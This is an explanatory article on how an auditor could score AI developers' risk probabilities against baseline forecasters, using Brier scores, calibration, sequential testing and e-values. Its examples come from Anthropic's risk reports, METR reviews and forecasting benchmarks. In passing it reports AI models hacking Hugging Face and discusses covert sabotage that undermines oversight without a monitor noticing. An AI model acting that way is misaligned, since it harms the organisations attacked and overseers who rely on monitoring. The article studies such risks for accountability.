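# Testing an AI developer's risk probabilities against a baseline forecaster with scoring rules and e-values

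## Probability forecasts, calibration and scores

AI developers publish statements about how likely their models are to reach dangerous capabilities or to cause severe harm. If a developer states this likelihood as a probability, an outsider can record it and later compare it with what happened. Meteorologists have long checked weather forecasts this way, though Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century. An auditor can use meteorologists' tools to compare an AI developer with a baseline forecaster, a reference source of probabilities that the developer has to beat, and see after some years which of the two did better.

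Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance that one of its models will play a part in a cyberattack of a stated severity within twelve months, and the baseline forecaster estimates 5%. Both expect no such attack, and even if one occurred, it would refute neither forecast, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. A single outcome is therefore little evidence of which forecaster is better. The auditor needs many such questions, a rule for scoring each forecast against its outcome, and a way to judge whether one forecaster's better score is due to luck.

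A probability forecast for a yes-or-no event is a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster states before the outcome is known. The developer's forecast is d, the baseline's is b, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A question is resolved once the auditor has recorded y under rules fixed in advance.

### Calibration and sharpness

Most people look first at calibration. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard illustration: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, 30% occur in the long run. To check the developer above, we would collect every event to which it assigned 2% and see whether about one in fifty happened. Calibration is therefore a property of a long list of forecasts, not of a single forecast of 2%.

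Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. An auditor could therefore measure the sharpness of a developer's forecasts on the day they are published, but sharpness alone doesn't show whether they are reliable. A developer that assigned 0.1% to every danger would be sharper than one that assigned 2%, but that wouldn't make its forecasts more believable. Gneiting and colleagues advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

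That advice sets a goal for forecasters, but an auditor needs a score to compare two of them when one is sharper and the other is better calibrated.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score of a forecast p is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome y, (p − y)², so lower is better. Say the developer forecasts a 2% chance of an attack in a given year and the baseline forecasts 5%. If there is no attack that year, the developer scores 0.0004 and the baseline scores 0.0025. The score gap, which is the baseline's score minus the developer's, is +0.0021, in the developer's favour. If there is an attack, the developer scores 0.9604 and the baseline scores 0.9025, for a gap of −0.0579. One attack therefore offsets the developer's total gain from about 28 questions without one.

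Squaring the difference may look like an arbitrary choice. The reason for it is that a forecaster cannot improve its expected Brier score by stating anything other than what it believes. Suppose the event has true probability π and the forecaster states p. With probability π the score is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p², so the expected score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π − 2πp + p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π).

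The last term does not contain p, so the forecast does not affect it. The term before it is zero when p = π and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the forecaster states the true probability. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability, and strictly proper if it is best only then. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their probabilities.

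The obvious alternative, the plain distance |p − y|, fails this test. Its expected value is

π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p = π + p(1 − 2π),

which is a straight line in p. If π is below one half the line slopes upward, and the best report is p = 0. If π is above one half, the best report is p = 1. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, list the absolute error among improper scores for this reason. The fault would do particular damage in an audit of rare harms. A developer that believes in a 2% risk and says so has an expected absolute error of 0.0392. If it says 0% instead, the figure falls to 0.02. An auditor who used this score would be paying developers to announce that their models carry no risk at all.

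Propriety also does some work when nobody is lying. Subtract the developer's expected Brier score from the baseline's and the term π(1 − π) cancels, leaving

(b − π)² − (d − π)².

So the expected score gap depends only on how far each forecast is from the true probability, and not on how hard the question is. A raw Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the unpredictability of the events, which is a good reason to compare the developer with another forecaster on the same questions. With d = 0.02 and b = 0.05, the expected gap is zero at the break-even probability, π = 0.035. The developer has the better expected score below 3.5%, and the baseline does above it.

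In practice, as Gneiting and colleagues note, the true distribution π remains hypothetical, and the auditor has only forecasts and outcomes to work with. The auditor can average each forecaster's scores over many resolved questions and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. In the long run, a forecaster who states the true probabilities will win this comparison under any strictly proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that when both forecasters are somewhat wrong, which is more usual, different proper scores can rank them differently no matter how much data comes in, so the auditor has to choose the score with care.

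### Why the better-calibrated forecaster can be the worse one

Suppose that half of a large set of events have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all the events happen. A second forecaster can tell the two groups apart but is underconfident, giving 0.8 to the likely events and 0.2 to the unlikely ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because the events given 0.8 happen 90% of the time.

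The formula above gives the expected Brier scores. The constant forecast is always 0.4 away from the true probability, so it scores 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.25. The timid forecast is always 0.1 away, so it scores 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10, which is much better even though the forecast is miscalibrated.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Loss from miscalibration | Remaining loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
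| 0.5 for every event | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | no | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 (the truth) | yes | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The middle columns follow a standard split of the Brier score, which Foster and Hart describe in *Calibeating* as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how well the forecaster has sorted the events into groups, which reflects expertise. The constant forecaster doesn't sort the events at all. The timid forecaster sorts them perfectly but assigns the groups slightly wrong probabilities, which adds 0.01 to its Brier score.

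A developer could be calibrated without showing any knowledge of which of its models are dangerous. It could look up how often a certain kind of incident has occurred across the industry and assign that frequency to every model it releases. If the frequency held steady, its forecasts would be calibrated. Meteorologists call a forecaster that uses the historical frequency in this way the climatological forecaster, and they often use it as a reference for others to beat. Foster and Hart argue that forecasters should not be tested by their calibration score, because a forecaster can always make it arbitrarily small, and they recommend the Brier score instead. A calibration test can still show that a developer's probabilities are systematically too low, but not that the developer knows more than the baseline.

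### Luck, p-values and repeated looks

Better forecasting tends to lower the average score, but chance can lower it too. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) lists the probabilities that several sources gave the Washington Nationals in each of the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. The Nationals won four. The average Brier score was 0.302 for the website FiveThirtyEight, 0.295 for the Las Vegas betting odds, and 0.250 for a constant forecast of 50%. An imaginary fan of the team, invented by Choe and Ramdas, never gave the Nationals less than 60% and scored 0.274. This is weak evidence that the fan understands baseball better than the bookmakers, because the Nationals were the underdogs and happened to win, and seven games are too few to average out that luck.

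To account for luck, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the claim they try to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that the baseline is at least as good as the developer. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of results at least as unfavourable to it as those observed. By convention, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. This rule has a 5% error rate, meaning that if the baseline is at least as good, the auditor wrongly rejects the null hypothesis in at most 5% of audits.

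Suppose that, in a simplified audit, 85 questions resolve, all like the one at the start, with the developer at 2% and the baseline at 5%. Suppose also that the events are independent and have the same true probability. Under the Brier score, the null hypothesis is then that this probability is at least 3.5%. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that no event occurs is at most 0.965⁸⁵, or 4.8%, so if none occurs, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and concludes in the developer's favour. If one event occurred, the p-value would be about 20%. The developer would still have the better average score, but a lead of that size is too likely to arise by chance to be strong evidence.

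P-values are often misread. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, stresses that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that a non-significant result does not mean there is no effect. A p-value of 4.8% therefore does not mean that the developer has a 95.2% chance of being better than the baseline, and a p-value of 20% does not prove that the baseline is better.

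More importantly for audits, they also stress that the 5% error rate holds only if the auditor follows the plan for which the test was designed. A classical test assumes one look at a sample size fixed beforehand. Suppose the auditor sees one or more events in the first 85 questions, carries on, and tests again at 134, where a total of one event gives a p-value just under 5% and is enough to reject. Each test on its own has an error rate below 5%, but every extra look is another opportunity to reject by chance, and the auditor stops only when the results favour the developer. If the true probability is exactly 3.5%, the auditor wrongly rejects at the first look in 4.8% of audits. The second look adds the 2.6% of audits with one event in the first 85 questions and none in the next 49, which raises the error rate to 7.4%. A third look at 178 questions, where two events or fewer are enough to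 reject, raises it to 9.2%.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, worked out how far this goes for a standard comparison of two medical treatments that are in fact equally good. Testing at the 5% level, evenly spaced looks at the growing data give a false positive with the following probabilities:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
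| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

With no limit on the number of looks, the chance rises to certainty. Pocock also asked the people running 40 cancer trials, who were trained researchers with protocols, what they did. Thirty-three had analysed their results during the trial, and of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, suspect that the habit is also common in forecast evaluation, because the data arrive one at a time and evaluators are tempted to stop when they see enough evidence, or to continue when they see not quite enough.

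Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter threshold at each look. Someone who plans ten looks can test at about 1% each time and keep the overall error rate at 5%. The number of looks has to be set in advance, which suits a clinical trial whose organisers meet twice a year but works much less well for an audit of AI risk statements, because questions resolve at irregular times, developers add new ones with each model, and readers will want updated results after every incident.

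An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the forecasts and outcomes, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. An auditor can keep a running version, called an e-process, check it as often as they like and stop at any time without raising the error rate above the chosen level.

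## Turning a developer's risk statement into forecasts that can be scored

An auditor needs a probability from the developer to compute a score gap, but developers' published statements are usually too vague to supply one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works on investigations at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviews developers' risk assessments, and would rather see outsiders produce new evidence about the risk than audit companies' current claims. An auditor who wants a track record can instead ask the developer for probabilities of events that outsiders can observe.

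### Ratings in words

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to publish a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. The first under its current policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, has a summary table with four ratings:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
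| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Directly below the table, Anthropic writes that the risks are low for all four, so "low" can evidently include "very low".

The percentage in Anthropic's footnote on sabotage is an example of a threshold for setting priorities, not a forecast. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of some other global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more in relative terms. If the chance of that catastrophe were 2%, a 50% increase would make it 3%. Nobody could observe that increase, so even a precise probability of such sabotage would have no outcome to score it against.

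The ratings also move in ways that are hard to interpret. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, kept the rating at very low while putting the risk higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to low. That report covers sabotage under the broader heading of misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways its developer would object to. When Anthropic released its next models, it attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

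Anthropic also revised one of its February ratings. The Next Web reports that the company now rates the biological-weapons risk its models posed that month as low, rather than "very low" as first published, because the February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic was right to correct the record, but an auditor now has two ratings for the same month and has to know which one counts.

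### The August report's formula

In August, Anthropic also set out how the parts of misalignment risk fit together. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, goes through the steps. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations after safeguards have done their work. It then considers misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, and divides this into three types: misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that shows up across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each type i, the risk is a product of three factors:

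risk from type i = Pᵢ × Hᵢ × Uᵢ,

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm expected if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum over the three types, plus the risk from pathways that Anthropic hasn't listed and the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose.

Anthropic states the inputs to this calculation in words, and none of the eight numbered claims in its argument contains a figure. For instance, it calls unknown misalignment across many inputs "very unlikely" and says the harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and think safeguards would stop 80% of the harm, while another might read the same words as 5% and 50%. The first gets P × U = 0.02% and the second gets 2.5%, which is 125 times as much, before either has estimated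 H.

Even with a number for every factor, the auditor would not have a forecast to score, because a scoring rule needs the probability of a particular event and the formula gives an expected amount of harm. In the formula, a 10% chance of some harm counts the same as a 1% chance of a harm ten times as large. P is a probability, but Anthropic's definition allows for misaligned computations that nobody can observe. A question about whether a hidden form of misalignment exists resolves as yes if researchers discover it, but stays open if they find nothing, because it might still be hidden.

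Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the terms. It can still be used to check for consistency. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and since no term in the sum can be negative, the total risk can't be lower than that.

### What outside reviewers can settle

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings in 2026, and it repeatedly accepted the rating but criticised the argument for it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February document, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no". METR would probably have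 disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The August ratings got a similar reception. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

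Reviews like these test the reasoning behind a rating, which a scoring rule doesn't assess. They can't show whether the company's probabilities are accurate, partly because METR and Anthropic could both call a risk "low" when one means 0.5% and the other means 5%.

### Forecasts by a developer's staff

An individual at an AI company may be willing to be more precise. Suppose a developer's co-founder tells an interviewer there is an over 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, will arrive before 2028, and then offers 65% as a best guess. "Over 50%" could not be scored because it is a range, not a single probability. The 65% has a deadline and could be scored once somebody fixed a test for AGI. Its Brier score would be 0.1225 if AGI arrived in time and 0.4225 if it did not.

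Even so, an auditor should record this as the co-founder's forecast, not the company's. Colleagues may disagree with a founder, and a company's published position can be a compromise that none of them would have written alone. Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review that one of its own models wrote after reading internal documents, which The Next Web quotes. Senior people argued on both sides, so if the auditor had treated one person's view as the company's, the result would have depended on whom the auditor picked. With hundreds of employees giving interviews, the auditor could also easily find one after the event who had been right. The auditor should score a forecast as the company's only if the company submitted it for scoring.

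### What to fix in advance

To ask about harm from a model acting without instructions, the auditor might use this question: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an Anthropic model enter another organisation's computer systems without that organisation's permission, when no person has instructed it to, and cause losses of at least $1 million?" Most of the effort goes into writing the rules for resolving the question.

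**The event** should be one that people with different theories of AI would all recognise. "Will a misaligned model cause serious harm?" fails this test because Anthropic's threat model excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so the resolver would have to decide why the model acted as it did. Mowshowitz discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The hack could count as intentional harm. Mowshowitz sees most of the damage around it as incidental, but still regards the incident as misalignment in a high-stakes setting. Someone applying Anthropic's definition might disagree, but both could agree that a model had entered systems without permission. The question above still requires the resolver to find out what people told the model to do, but the resolver can learn that from logs and witnesses.

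**The deadline** needs two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. Anthropic's August report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. METR's review of the report's section on automated research came out on 5 November, almost four months after that period ended. An auditor who stopped accepting evidence in August would have missed the review. For the question above, the event has to happen by the end of 2027, and the auditor might accept evidence published up to 31 March 2028.

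**The evidence** is a particular problem when most of it belongs to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. It is safest to write questions that public documents can settle. For this one, that would be a statement by Anthropic, the affected organisation or a government agency. If only internal evidence can settle a question, the company could give an outsider access and let that person publish just a yes or no. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions on similar terms, but readers then have to trust the outsider's reading of material they cannot see.

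The rules should also cover the case where no qualifying statement appears by the evidence date. The natural answer is no, although the question is then whether anyone has reported such an incident, which is slightly different from whether one has happened. Some questions may become impossible to answer, for example because a company stops publishing the report they depend on. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether to cancel those questions or resolve them another way, because both forecasters may have a preference once the problem arises.

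**The resolver** is the person or panel that applies these rules. Both forecasters should accept the resolver before either states a probability, and the developer should not fill the role, for incentive reasons discussed later. A panel of three can settle disagreements by majority vote.

**The locking date** is when both forecasts become final. The developer and baseline should submit at the same time, before the window opens. The auditor should archive the forecasts, the question and any document it mentions, because companies sometimes edit documents after publishing them. Anthropic published its April risk update on the 7th and had revised it by the 10th, partly to clarify which risks some paragraphs were about. For a question about a published rating, the auditor should specify that the first published version counts. Otherwise a correction like the one to February's biological-weapons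 rating could reverse an answer six months later.

An auditor needs a rule for **revised forecasts** because forecasters learn things while a question is open. Suppose the developer locks in 2% and the baseline 5%. In June a near miss leads the developer to raise its forecast to 10%, and in October the event happens. With the locked forecasts, the score gap is −0.0579, in the baseline's favour. If the auditor scored the developer's revised forecast instead, the developer would score 0.81 against the baseline's 0.9025, and the gap would be +0.0925. The developer would win because its forecast drew on about five more months of news than the baseline's.

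A forecast also goes out of date as time passes, even if nobody learns anything. If the risk is constant through the year and nothing has happened by July, a January forecast of 2% for the whole year implies only about 1% for the remaining half. The simplest rule is to score only the locked forecasts on the original question, and to open a new question with a new window whenever the auditor wants to let both sides update. Quarterly windows would let them do so every three months.

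### One rating, three questions

With these rules, the auditor can look for questions that bear on the August rating of misalignment risk as "low". Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine the company's oversight without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if this one did, so the auditor can ask whether the models have such a capability. The auditor can also ask what Anthropic's next risk classification will be, and can include the harm question above.

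| Target | Question for 2027 | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A capability result | Will an outside evaluator find that an Anthropic model completes at least 20% of the tasks in an agreed sabotage test without a monitor noticing? | The evaluator's published score on the archived version of the test |
| The company's own classification | Will Anthropic publish a risk report that rates misalignment risk higher than "low"? | The first published version of each report |
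| A real harm | Will an Anthropic model enter another organisation's systems uninstructed and without permission, causing losses of at least $1 million? | Public statements by Anthropic, the affected organisation or a government agency |

Anthropic would then have to give three probabilities. The auditor can't derive them from the word "low", because that rating is about catastrophes. A company could consistently believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely and that a million-dollar incident is quite likely.

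An auditor who assigned probabilities to the developer's words would be testing their own interpretation of those words. Suppose the baseline gives the harm question 5% and the true probability is 3%. If the auditor translates the developer's view as 2%, the developer has the better expected Brier score, since 2% is closer to 3% than 5% is. If the auditor chooses 0.5%, the baseline has the better expected score. A developer that declines to give numbers has no forecasts to score, and the auditor should report that it declined.

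### What each kind of target measures

Capability questions are the easiest to settle, and they can resolve every time a company finishes a model. Mowshowitz lists three Anthropic models' scores on a test of how well they could substitute for the company's researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal system called Model 2. Before the last score, a forecaster could have given a probability that the next model would pass 60%. The answer wasn't obvious, because the score had just gone down.

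A test stops measuring improvement once models reach the top of its scale. According to The Next Web, this has happened to Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research. The auditor should therefore set the pass mark well below the maximum and keep the tasks, the scoring and the amount of help the model gets fixed. Even then, a forecaster who predicts test scores well may not predict harm well.

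Questions about a company's own risk classification also look easy to resolve, since the resolver only has to read a document. The forecasting platform Metaculus has questions about when developers will report reaching their risk thresholds. These make good templates because they name a company, a threshold and a public announcement. Their weakness is that the company writes the threshold and decides whether to announce reaching it.

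In February, for example, an auditor might have asked whether Anthropic would report by the end of August that one of its models had reached its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold then covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic had changed the wording to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give significant uplift to the relevant people but did not meet the new threshold. The question would have resolved as no, although under the old wording the answer might well have been yes. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will again change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing.

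The auditor can copy the threshold into the question as it stood on the locking date and ask an outsider to apply it. That prevents the rewording from deciding the answer, but it brings back the need for judgement. This judgement can be hard even with extensive access to internal data, which METR had when it said only that it was plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The auditor also has to choose between asking whether a model has crossed the threshold and asking whether the company will report that one has. The second question is easier to resolve, but forecasting it well depends mostly on knowing the company's intentions, which the baseline does not.

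Harm questions come closest to what the public wants to know, but they rarely resolve as yes, and investigators may disagree about whether the model or the people using it caused the damage. The auditor can lower the loss threshold to get more events, but this moves the question further from catastrophe, which in Anthropic's reports means things like existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The forecast still constrains the original rating, because a developer that gives the million-dollar incident a probability of 2% cannot consistently give more than 2% to any catastrophe that would have to include such an incident in the same year. It could give that catastrophe 1% or one in a million, and its score on the harm question would be the same either way.

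Other parts of the rating can't be scored. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. An auditor observes only one world, with all the developers in it, so can't score a forecast about the difference. The harm Anthropic is most concerned about may also come long after its cause. If a model corrupted safety research in 2027 and nobody detected it, all three questions could resolve as no, and a developer that had given each a low probability would score well.

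## Choosing the baseline forecaster

To score a developer's answers to questions like these, the auditor needs a second set of probabilities to compare them with. If the true probability is π, the baseline's forecast is b and the developer's is d, the expected gap in Brier score is (b − π)² − (d − π)². The developer can therefore win with inaccurate forecasts if the baseline's are worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model will reach a dangerous capability this year, and the baseline gives 30% while the developer gives 60%. The developer has badly underestimated the danger, but its expected gap is 0.36 − 0.09 = +0.27, and it would easily win over a run of such questions.

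### Base rates and trends

The simplest baseline is a constant base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Suppose five developers have each operated for three years, and the only qualifying incident happened at one of them last year. One incident in 15 company-years gives each company a 6.7% chance of an incident in the coming year. Counting only last year gives one in five, or 20%. An auditor could defend either count, so they have to choose one before seeing the developer's forecast. There are no past catastrophes to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction due to AI is too unlike past events for anyone to calculate its odds from them.

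Beating a base rate shows that the developer knows something the past frequency leaves out, but what it knows could be very little. If incidents are becoming more common, a developer could beat the base rate by adding a few percentage points to the past frequency for every model it releases, without knowing which models are dangerous.

For test scores, the auditor can fit a line to earlier models' scores, extend it to the next model, and use the scatter around the line to get a probability. Suppose the line gives 60% for the next model, and earlier scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A score of 70% would be 1.25 standard deviations above the line, so the chance of scoring at least 70% is about 11%. A developer that beats this baseline probably knows something about the particular model, beyond the fact that models improve.

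The auditor must also choose where the trend line starts and what scale to draw it on. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including Todd's own, and found that both choices mattered. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

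### Panels and markets

A panel of people can consider things that trend lines leave out. The usual candidates are experts in the subject and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys both groups about AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

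Beating such a panel would show that the developer forecasts better than well-informed outsiders, which is probably what most readers would want to know. The drawback is that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 5 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 5%. Results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing contest for AI forecasters, show that market prices are hard to beat. Each round has 500 questions about future events, so the models cannot have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market"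 questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and most entrants see the market's price from ten days before the deadline.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found that 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The median superforecaster and a system from the company Cassi AI came closest to beating the price. A developer that beat an active market on questions about its own models would therefore be unusual.

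Few such markets exist, though, and a price is only informative if enough people trade. An auditor could open markets on the audit's own questions, but the developer's employees might then trade on what they know, and the developer could score worse than a price its own staff had set.

### Ensembles of language models

Language models can answer any question the auditor writes, on the same day and at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard that uses them to forecast catastrophes every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. According to the launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute takes the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family,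 and reports the unweighted median of their forecasts.

The launch figures, from 10 September 2026, are for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The experts answered similar questions in the May–June survey.

| Period | AI-caused, AIRO | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
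| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 varied around the median, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The forecasts also depend on how fast AI improves. Each model estimated the capability index score that had a one-in-four chance of being exceeded within six months. When each model assumed its own score, the ensemble's forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

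An auditor can't do much with these particular numbers, because the year will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, and forecasts of 0.01% and 0.001% will then get almost identical Brier scores. The procedure is more useful, because the auditor could give the same kind of ensemble the question about a million-dollar incident, or one about next year's test scores.

The evidence for trusting the answers comes largely from ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system,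 from Cassi AI, a test of the null hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and expected general-purpose models, then about six months behind the specialised systems, to match the best humans by the end of the year.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

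For an audit, it matters more whether the models' skill carries over to unusual questions. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* considered AI strong where data are plentiful and weaker where data are sparse. Data on most harms from AI are sparse. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were improving but still behind top superforecasters. An auditor should therefore be wary of asking a model "If the developer releases this model, will it cause an incident?"

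The models may do better on capability questions. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave panels of language models the results of several AI agents on a cybersecurity test and asked them to predict the success rate of one more. On three such tests, the two leading models they used were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents' results. On one test, however, the panels' errors were largest when the agent in question had outperformed every agent they had been shown, as a developer's newest model often will.

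### How these forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters have a much worse record on AI progress than they do in general. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the best score was 40% a year before the deadline and 94% by September 2026.

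AI forecasters made similar mistakes. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025, whereas a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

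Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a forecaster would have done quite well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. A developer that shared this optimism could have beaten a panel of superforecasters on many capability questions without special insight into which models were dangerous.

Choosing forecasters who follow AI closely doesn't entirely solve the problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They did less well on whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models, which is close to what an audit would ask:

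| OpenAI's risk category | Median probability of a higher level | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | raised | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | raised | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | raised | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | none |

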